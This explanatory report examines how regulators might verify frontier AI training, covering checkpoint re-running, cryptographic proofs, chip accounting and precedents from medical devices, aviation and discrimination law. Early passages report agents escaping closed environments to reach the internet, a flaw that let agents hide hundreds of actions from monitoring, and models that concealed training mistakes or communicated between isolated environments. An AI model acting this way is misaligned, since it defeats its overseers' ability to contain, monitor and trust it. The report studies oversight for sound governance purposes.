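Before restarting training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed RL training on 1 October, but barred live internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially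 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may still exist.

OpenAI turned the ban on internet access into a general policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company considers it irresponsible to connect frontier models to the live internet during training, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before public release. The policy also addresses September's slow response. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a mechanism for research workloads halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

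The agent in September already had instructions to stay offline, so the policy matters mainly because of the controls and tests that come with it.

### What an inspector could check

These rules differ greatly in how much they leave to judgement:

| Rule | Record that would reveal a breach | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Graders must not see the chain of thought | The text sent to each grader | Whether reasoning that a model puts in its answer counts |
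| No live internet access in frontier training | Network logs | Which models count as "frontier" |
| Staff pause a run unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Times of the alert and the pause | Which alerts are serious |
| Largest run waits for more evidence of alignment | None specified | Almost everything |

The precise rules are also narrow. An inspector could confirm that OpenAI had hidden the reasoning from its graders and disconnected its training from the internet, but still not know whether the model was safe to release. The last rule comes closest to covering what the public wants to know, but it would be the hardest for an inspector to check.

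### The developer as judge

So far, the companies themselves have decided whether they complied. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI set the conditions for ending the September pause, tested whether it had met them and restarted training. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

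The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

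A developer can also rewrite its rules. When Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could change the contents at any time. He expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does, but reads it as a plan that depends on trust and contains little that would bind the company.

Disclosure also depends on the developer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports that any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases can take longer. The six incidents it disclosed included models that concealed mistakes during training and models that communicated between training environments meant to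 be isolated. The earliest incident dated from the previous October.

The companies deserve some credit because OpenAI delayed valuable work and both published mistakes that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But published breaches are a poor way to compare developers, because one that never scanned its old training runs would have nothing to report. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's account of the grading accident reasonable for a reader who trusts the company, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of choosing its evidence selectively, which is the kind of reader a regulator usually has to plan for.

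On 16 November, OpenAI expanded outside access by signing agreements with four assessors, who can receive training data, source code and partly trained models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The companies still choose their own reviewers, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what those reviewers could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Anthropic said that its previous reviewers had decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new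 ones.

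## Can an outsider check how a model was trained?

OpenAI scanned its own past training runs and found that its graders had seen the chain of thought. An outsider would have to trust the company's report of the result, and a developer that had broken a rule on purpose would have good reason to lie. To enforce a rule on training, a regulator needs to know that the developer's training record is accurate and complete.

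### Assessors inside the company

The most direct check is to send people to read the code and logs and question the staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections.

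AI companies have little experience with outsiders checking how they trained a model. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither investigation tested whether a developer had trained a model as it claimed.

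Assessors could check how a model was trained by reading the training code and a sample of what each grader received. This should work well for honest mistakes, because a resident assessor can ask the responsible engineer about anything odd. It is weaker against fraud, because the developer produces the logs. Someone has to repeat some of the training calculation to find out whether the logs describe the model on sale.

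### Re-running part of the training

Anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings can repeat a training run, but a full repeat takes as much computation as the original. A government that repeated every model's training would have to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023).

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check, which uses the intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, that developers save during training:

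1. The developer hands over the checkpoints, the code, the settings and the data in the order the model saw it.
2. The auditor picks some segments, each being the training between one checkpoint and the next.
3. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

If the two sets of weights are too far apart, the record is false for that segment.

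Suppose 2% of the segments are false and the auditor picks segments at random. The chance that *n* of them are all genuine is 0.98^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3. The auditor therefore needs to re-run 149 segments for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

That is 1.5% of the training in a run with 10,000 segments and about 14% in a run with 1,000. Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for the audit but require more storage. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) says that each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so 10,000 of them could fill ten petabytes or more.

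Sampling works best when a violation affects much of the training, as a forbidden reward probably would. If only one of 10,000 segments were false, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove that they owned a model. Choi and colleagues adapted their method for regulators and called it "proof of training data". They had to account for a developer willing to spend more on faking a training record than on the training itself. Researchers have defeated some of the early schemes, and Choi and colleagues do not claim that theirs is provably secure.

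They added a test that is cheap enough to use on every segment. A model does unusually well on text it has just learned from, so they measure

*M* = average error on text the model has never seen − error on the declared text

*M* should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing the text. If it doesn't, the developer probably didn't train on the text in that segment. When run on 1% of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the training computation.

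The test cannot find data that the developer left out of the record, because the auditor has no copy of that data to check. Re-running part of the training can reveal the omission. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared text from GitHub to one segment of a training run, the repeated segment ended up measurably further from the developer's checkpoint than it would have if all the data had been declared. They warn that smaller additions could escape detection. Even small additions can matter, since Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat from data in which only 1% of the examples contained cheating.

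The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, though the memorisation test also worked on models with up to a billion weights. The larger limitation is that the full method does not cover reinforcement learning (RL), because the developer must fix the data and their order before training, and in RL the model generates its data during training.

An auditor could still check parts of an RL record. For the coding agent, the auditor could rerun the hidden tests on the 10,240 recorded attempts, confirm the rewards and repeat some of the weight updates. The auditor would also need evidence that the recorded attempts came from the model.

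### Why honest runs do not match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

A GPU divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. The differences are tiny, but they accumulate over a training run until the weights are clearly different.

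The auditor therefore has to accept an approximate match. Choi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

where *W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W*₁ is the developer's next checkpoint and *Ŵ* is the auditor's result. A value of 0.1 means that the two results are a tenth as far apart as the weights moved during the segment. A strict limit will reject some honest developers, while a loose one leaves room for small changes to the data.

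*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat a training run and get exactly the same result. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases. The auditor rounds those cases the same way. In tests, repeated runs matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both for an image model with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

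If training can be reproduced exactly, the two sides can compare short fingerprints (hashes) of the weights, which change completely if any weight changes. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones from halfway through training, then halfway through whichever part contains the disagreement, and so on. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find the segment where the runs diverged. A judge can settle the dispute by having that one segment repeated.

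This would suit a court well, but the auditor has to repeat the whole training run first, and Srivastava and colleagues left the problem of training across many machines to future work. In later related work, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that software can exactly predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding when the GPU is running a finished model.

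### Protecting trade secrets

An auditor who re-runs the training needs the developer's data, code and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to share these, and OpenAI already treats the amount of text in its training runs as a trade secret.

One way to protect a developer's sensitive information is to control what auditors can take away. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting auditors, supervising their work, and making them wait before they join a competitor. The developer could remove sensitive details from a public report, but could not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Shavit suggests using a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first submit only fingerprints of its records, then load the records onto the cluster, where the auditor's programs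 would check them and report whether they passed.

Joshua Kroll and co-authors proposed a more ambitious answer in "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), a law review article on automated decisions. They wanted organisations to use cryptography to prove that they had followed a procedure without publishing it. The main tool for this is the zero-knowledge proof. For training, it works roughly like this:

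1. The developer publishes fingerprints of its data and weights, which commit it to those exact numbers.
2. It rewrites the training calculation as a very large set of equations.
3. It produces a short proof that the committed numbers satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, and the numbers stay secret.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the committed weights or data. A regulator might ask how many documents contain terms from a blocklist, without seeing any of the documents.

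The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. If the same ratio applied to the coding agent, proving its longest run, which took 401 GPU-hours, would keep its eight GPUs busy for almost six years. LoRA is a relatively easy case because it changes only a small share of the model's weights.

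Re-running the training is much faster than using Kaizen, a cryptographic system. For a small image model, Srivastava and colleagues needed 6 seconds per training step, compared with 22 minutes for Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes for Kaizen, which is still 150 times as long as 6 seconds.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by having the developer prove the model's score on a test instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The developer cannot adjust the model after seeing the questions, so this would be a good way to enforce a performance rule while keeping the weights secret. But the proof doesn't show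 how the developer trained the model, so a model trained on a forbidden reward could pass.

Even a full proof of training shows only that the developer ran the stated calculation. If the coding agent's developers had produced a valid proof of every step, the pandas test would still have rejected correct repairs.

Secure hardware is a faster option. The chip signs a statement of what it ran, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

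### Accounting for chips

All of these methods check a run that the developer has declared, so a developer could declare a lawful run and carry out another in secret. Shavit's proposal is meant to catch the secret run by accounting for the chips.

Each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times. The developer would keep a training record to account for every fingerprint, and governments would keep a register of who owns each chip. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, check them for tampering and ask the developer for the record that matches each fingerprint. If the developer had no matching record, or the record showed forbidden training, the inspectors would have found a violation.

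Suppose a developer owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough to exceed a legal limit by about 10^25 operations. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of saving at least one in a 30-day inspection period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence of the run. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 770 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

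Shavit estimates that the checks would take about 232 inspectors in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Nobody has built this system. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. MIRI has since investigated whether signals from a GPU can reveal hidden training. The plan also relies on checking training records, so it has the same weaknesses as re-running.

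### Training on scattered chips

A developer might try to stay off the register by spreading a run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for sites that each stay below the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, 16 H100s or the equivalent, and communicate over ordinary internet connections. He estimated what it would take to exceed three compute thresholds:

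| Threshold (operations) | Where it comes from | Cost of hardware | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues' treaty | $1.6 million | 2 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 34 |
| 10^26 | California's Senate Bill 53 | $3.8 billion | 4,706 |

Rahman works at MIRI, so he was reporting a weakness in his own institute's proposal. The top row is the most worrying because two small sites need few staff and little money.

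The higher estimates are less certain because the largest published run using this family of methods took only 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the figure in the bottom row. The resulting models would also be worse than models trained with the same compute in a single data centre, because small sites limit the size of the model. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre.

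He rates detection methods instead of giving probabilities. He rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. He also rates whistleblower rewards as highly effective against companies but poor against states. A company running a large network of sites would need many workers, and any of them could report it. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic. He also recommends registering sites by their chips' total memory as well as their speed, which would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by roughly half.

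None of this would reveal a small training run. Training the coding agent took only eight GPUs, so a developer could train a similar agent on a forbidden reward without coming near any proposed limit on unregistered hardware.

### Is this easier than inspecting internals?

| Check | What a pass shows | Added cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident assessors | The records and the staff's accounts are consistent | Staff time and access to secrets | Visits of six days and three weeks, neither about training records |
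| Re-running samples | The sampled segments produce roughly the declared weights | The share of training repeated | GPT-2, 124 million weights |
| Exact re-run | The whole declared run produces exactly these weights | A second, slower run | Fine-tuning of GPT-2 |
| Cryptographic proof | The stated calculation produced these weights from the committed data | About 1,000 times the training step | Single LoRA steps, up to 13 billion weights |
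| Chip accounting | Large hidden runs are unlikely | Inspectors and new chip features | None |

As legal tests, methods that repeat or prove the training calculation have clear advantages over reading a model's internals. They address a defined question, whether these data and settings produce these weights, and nobody has to interpret patterns of activity inside the model. An auditor who re-runs random segments can calculate the chance of missing a violation of a given size, and two auditors who repeat a run exactly will get the same answer.

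Interpretability is ahead in that developers already use it on their largest models. The exact re-runs of training used models thousands of times smaller, and nobody has shown that the method works at full scale. But the remaining obstacles to re-runs are mostly cost, engineering and access, while people inspecting a model's internals also lack a theory of what to look for.

Proving that a developer did no other training is like proving that a model has no hidden aim, because both require ruling out something unseen. The training problem is easier for a model on sale, because its weights must match those at the end of the verified record, and a secret extra stage of training would cause a mismatch. Chip accounting is needed mainly for models that a developer never discloses.

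A verified record also has to go back far enough. The coding agent's record begins with Qwen3.5-9B, a model from another developer, so an audit could confirm all 80 steps of RL without showing how Qwen3.5-9B itself was trained.

An auditor can't re-run a segment of training if the developer has deleted its checkpoints. So a regulator that expects these methods to improve would have to require developers to keep checkpoints, data order and random seeds now. Shavit suggests companies could already publish fingerprints of their training records, which would make the records harder to alter later.

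## How do medicine, aviation and discrimination law handle opaque models?

Regulators in some fields already deal with models that nobody can fully interpret. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve in advance a manufacturer's method for retraining a device. European aviation officials are drafting requirements for how companies train models for aircraft, and some scholars of discrimination law want courts to start by examining a firm's training choices. All three fields also rely on testing the finished model or measuring its effects, which is easier than it would be for a chatbot because most of the models do a single job.

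### Retraining plans for medical devices

A manufacturer that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety usually has to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to keep retraining a model on data from new patients. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

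FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on new patients, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the model to a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data.
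2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and install the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and of all the changes together.

The FDA issued a new edition of its recommendations in August 2025. They are not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could have it seized or seek an injunction.

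The FDA reviews the training procedure in the protocol, which should state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, and which parts of the model may change. The manufacturer should justify each planned change to the network's architecture. It should also keep the test data out of the training process and generally collect them at different sites from the training data.

The manufacturer sets the pass marks before it retrains the model. If the new version misses them, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The record would expose a manufacturer that kept retraining until a version passed by luck.

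The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because a comparison with the latest version alone could hide a slow decline. Five updates that each lost two percentage points of accuracy might all look acceptable, but together they would make the device ten points less accurate than the one the FDA first reviewed.

Plans are still fairly uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, and more than half of those 28 were for radiology.

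### One device under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. When scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA received the original application in June 2022 and authorised the device in 2024.

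*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the device's plan. Version 1 uses only the scan, and version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). If the lung measurement is missing, the device falls back on version 1.

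IMVARIA trained the new network on the same patients as version 1 and tested both versions on 300 others. The new version had to detect more than 30% of IPF cases and correctly rule out IPF in more than 80% of patients without it. It also could not score more than 10 percentage points below version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
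| 83 patients with IPF | 34 | 37 |
| 217 patients without IPF | 188 | 191 |

Version 2 passed. The versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. With so few disagreements, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not claim that the improvement is more than chance. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, whose disease is hardest to see, both versions detected just 11.8% of IPF cases.

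The FDA authorised the device to give doctors additional information, which they would consider alongside the patient's symptoms and other tests. A pass mark of 30% would be alarming if the device made the diagnosis by itself.

IMVARIA employs several of the study's authors, and the study used the same 300 patients on whom the company had validated version 1. The developers did not train on these patients, but an independent group would be a stronger test, especially if the company reuses the same 300 patients for later updates.

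Accounts of the plan's date differ. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that it was part of the original authorisation. A database entry from the FDA (2025) confirms that the agency authorised a plan, but shows that it cleared "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025, about four months after receiving the application. In July 2026, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues recommended version 2 as the primary model.

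Nobody had to explain how either network recognises IPF. The FDA's approach therefore supports the idea that a regulator can manage without inspecting internals. It offers less support for replacing inspection with training rules, because the manufacturer still has to test every retrained version on patients with known diagnoses. The plan only removes the need for the FDA to review each test result before release.

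The approach also depends on the device's narrow purpose. Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the approved conditions of use would be difficult to judge in advance. General-purpose models have no comparable boundary. A change control plan that tested a model only on coding would have missed the misconduct that Schreiber and Goldstein found outside coding.

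A developer of coding agents could still file something similar. Before an RL run, it could declare the tasks and rewards, the tests the new model must pass, and the results that would block its release. This would work best for faults that tests can find, such as answering dangerous questions about biology, and less well for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The FDA doesn't have this problem with Fibresolve, because it can only label scans and nothing would lead it to treat a test patient differently from any other.

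### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with ordinary software. The usual target for a failure that could destroy a large aircraft is no more than about one per billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours (ln(20) × 10⁹) without a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years of flying.

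Aviation therefore regulates how companies write software as well as how it performs. Its main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and the first version was published in 1982. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each piece of code to one of those requirements, and measure how much of the code their tests run. They must produce more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious.

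Neural networks do not fit this system because nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement, as an engineer can with a line of code. A test that runs every part of the network also proves little, because almost every input uses almost every weight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with "learning assurance". A company would have to show that it had looked for errors in the learning process and corrected them, and that the model would perform well enough on new data. EASA set out the idea in guidance in 2021 and extended it in 2024.

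Consider a model that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. Under learning assurance, the company would carry out roughly these steps:

1. It defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the types of runway, the weather and the time of day.
2. It shows that its data cover those conditions and that the labels are correct, and it keeps the training and test data separate.
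3. It documents its choice of model and training method, trains the model and checks that the training was stable.
4. It tests the trained model on data kept back for this purpose, including unusual and degraded images.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, since the conversion can change the model's outputs.
6. It checks the whole system against the original requirements.

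The duties for data and training replace the link between requirements and code, but not performance testing, which happens at least twice, once on the trained model and again on the version installed in the aircraft. The company must also ensure the system stays safe even if the model is wrong, for example by comparing its output with another sensor.

EASA's approach is not yet in routine use. The agency published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for comment in November 2025. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were then still drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a joint technical standard intended to give companies a detailed way to comply.

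The 2024 guidance covers models that assist people or work alongside them, but not reinforcement learning or models that keep learning in flight. Aviation is therefore a useful precedent for regulating a runway detector, but aviation regulators have not yet dealt with the kind of training that worries Cohen and colleagues.

The safety record of flight software gives some reason to trust rules on how software is developed. But engineers wrote that software by hand and could read it when something went wrong. Only experience with trained networks can show whether similar rules will work as well for them.

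### The algorithm that trains and the one that decides

In discrimination law, a court often has to decide why an employer or lender treated two groups differently. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that this can be easier when the decision came from a model, even one nobody can explain, than when it came from a person, provided the court examines the right evidence.

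"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes two algorithms. The "screener" takes information about a person and returns a score, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. The "trainer" produces the screener from past data. The screener may be unreadable, but people decide what the trainer should predict, which information it may use and which past cases it learns from. A court can ask the firm to justify each of those decisions.

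An expert could test a modelling choice by keeping the data the same, changing what the model is trained to predict, and seeing whether the gap between two groups shrinks. Nobody can do this with a manager who has rejected a job applicant, because the manager's career can't be rerun with one experience changed. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, credit Kleinberg and co-authors with showing that regulators can trace a disparity to particular modelling choices. Regulators can do this only if firms keep their data and training records.

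### When the target is the fault

In a 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% qualified automatically.

At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers calculated that if the software had treated equally sick patients alike, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

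The software did not use race. The cause was the target its makers chose. They trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care and treated that cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

Suppose each illness leads to $1,000 of spending for patients in one group and $800 for patients in another. A patient in the first group with four illnesses costs $4,000, and so does a patient in the second group with five. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give both patients the same score, even though the second is sicker. More data or a better network would not remove this bias, because the model already does exactly what it was trained to do.

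Obermeyer and co-authors then trained models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

This is the clearest success for examining how a model was trained, because the fault lay in one human decision that anyone could understand, and changing it removed most of the bias. But the researchers found the disparity by comparing patients' scores with their medical records, not by reading a description of the training, and only then traced it to the target. An official who had read in advance that the model "predicts annual cost" might well have thought that sensible.

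The case also shows a weakness in performance rules. The software would have done well for both groups on a test of how accurately it predicted cost. The FDA addresses this problem in its guidance by asking how a manufacturer determines the right answer for each patient. For Fibresolve, specialists agreed on the diagnosis and had surgical tissue for 94.7% of the test patients. The hidden tests in Zhang and colleagues' coding study had the same kind of fault as the cost target.

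### Why limits on inputs are not enough

Anti-discrimination rules often forbid firms to use certain information, such as race or sex. *The Input Fallacy*, Talia Gillis's 2021 paper on lending, argues that such limits do not secure fair outcomes from machine learning. A model with hundreds of permitted inputs can combine them into a substitute for race, even without an obvious one such as postal codes. The health-care software is an even simpler counterexample, because the harm came from what it was trained to predict and would have remained if the inputs had revealed nothing about race.

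Removing an input can also harm the group that the removal is meant to protect. Suppose a past loan default strongly predicts another default for most borrowers, but only weakly for a group that lenders used to treat badly. A model that cannot distinguish the groups will apply the same penalty to everyone with a past default.

Gillis proposes testing what the trained model does. In a "discrimination stress test", a regulator runs the model on a chosen set of loan applicants and looks at who gets credit and on what terms. The idea comes from bank stress tests, in which supervisors calculate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession. Nobody has to understand the model, and the regulator can run the discrimination test before the firm lends any money.

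Blattner, Nelson and Spiess have studied another method, in which the regulator gets a simplified description of the model, such as how much each of a few variables affects the result. Gillis and colleagues explain that this description covers a few columns of the data, while a stress test covers a few rows. A stress test is easier to carry out and works well when the regulator can say which examples matter.

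Limits on inputs can still be useful. A legislature may want to protect privacy, or may consider it wrong to judge people by certain facts, regardless of how the limits affect the results. Gillis and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which such limits promote fairness when the regulator and the firm want very different things and the regulator knows enough in advance to choose the right limit.

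### Before training, after training or after use

Gillis and colleagues compare rules that apply at three points: before training, between training and use, and after use. They illustrate the choice with a lender that can lend freely or cautiously. Free lending is good for the public if the economy does well but harmful if it does badly, because some borrowers cannot repay:

| | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Public benefit, good economy | Public benefit, bad economy |
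|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend freely | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Lend cautiously | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lender's training data contain a clue about the economy. The clue is encouraging three times out of four, and the economy then does well two-thirds of the time. When the clue is discouraging, the economy always does badly. The public does best if the lender lends freely after an encouraging clue and cautiously after a discouraging one, but the lender earns more by lending freely in both cases.

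With no rule, the lender always lends freely, and the average public benefit is 2. A rule before training might forbid the lender to use the clue, but lending freely would still be the most profitable choice, so the benefit would stay at 2.

A rule after use might punish the lender whenever free lending coincides with a bad economy. If the penalty leaves the lender with −6, free lending after an encouraging clue would earn it

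⅔ · 6 + ⅓ · (−6) = 2

on average, compared with ⅔ · 4 + ⅓ · 1 = 3 for cautious lending. The lender therefore becomes cautious all the time, even when free lending would be better for everyone. The public benefit is again 2.

Under a rule that applies between training and use, the regulator examines the data and the trained model, and allows free lending only after seeing an encouraging clue. The public benefit rises to 2.75, minus the cost of the examination. If examinations are expensive, the regulator can wait and examine the model only when free lending has coincided with a bad economy. The lender behaves just as well because it knows an examination would expose a bad choice, but the regulator pays for one only a quarter of the time.

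This last arrangement resembles the health-care case, in which researchers noticed a disparity in the results and then traced it to the training. It is also a practical reason to make firms keep training records that no official will normally read. But some harm has to occur first. Obermeyer and co-authors found the bias in software already being used to decide which patients got help, and a regulator could not wait for an accident that might kill thousands.

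Examination is less necessary than the example makes it look, because a milder penalty would also work. If a bad result left the lender with anything between −3 and 1, it would choose free lending after an encouraging clue and cautious lending after a discouraging one, and the public benefit would be 2.75 without anyone examining the model. Gillis and colleagues accept that a lighter penalty can succeed here, but point out that penalties can fail when a firm cannot pay enough or when luck strongly influences the result.

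The calculation also assumes that the regulator can tell which policy the model follows, which is reasonable for a loan model that chooses between two kinds of lending. Gillis and colleagues show that even a crude description is enough if it separates the choices that matter, such as free lending from everything else. A description that groups free and cautious lending together is useless, however accurate it is otherwise. Researchers do not yet have a description that separates the relevant choices for hidden aims in a general-purpose agent.

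According to Gillis and colleagues, rules before training make sense when later examination is very costly, when the regulator's aims differ sharply from the firm's, or when restricting firms to simple models would lose little. Rudin's proposal to require readable models where they perform as well as opaque ones fits the last condition. Gillis and colleagues observe that people who fear an existential threat from AI often believe some combination of these conditions holds.

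The paper's preference for later rules therefore counts less against Cohen and colleagues' ban than it might seem to. The rules before training that it analyses in detail limit what data a firm may use. It does not calculate the effect of restricting rewards or task length. A ban on long-horizon training would also change what the model is trained to pursue, which the rule against using the clue does not do.

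### Disclosing the process instead of explaining the decision

Some laws try to deal with opaque models by giving people an explanation of the decisions that affect them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, refers to a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Tschider (2021) argues in *Beyond the "Black Box"* that this approach is often impractical and would not tell people what they need to know.

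Her first reason is technical. Complex models are hard to explain, and some also keep learning after release, so an explanation that is accurate one day might be wrong the next. Tschider calls this "dynamic inscrutability". Fewer models keep learning than she implies, since many, including Fibresolve, stay fixed between updates.

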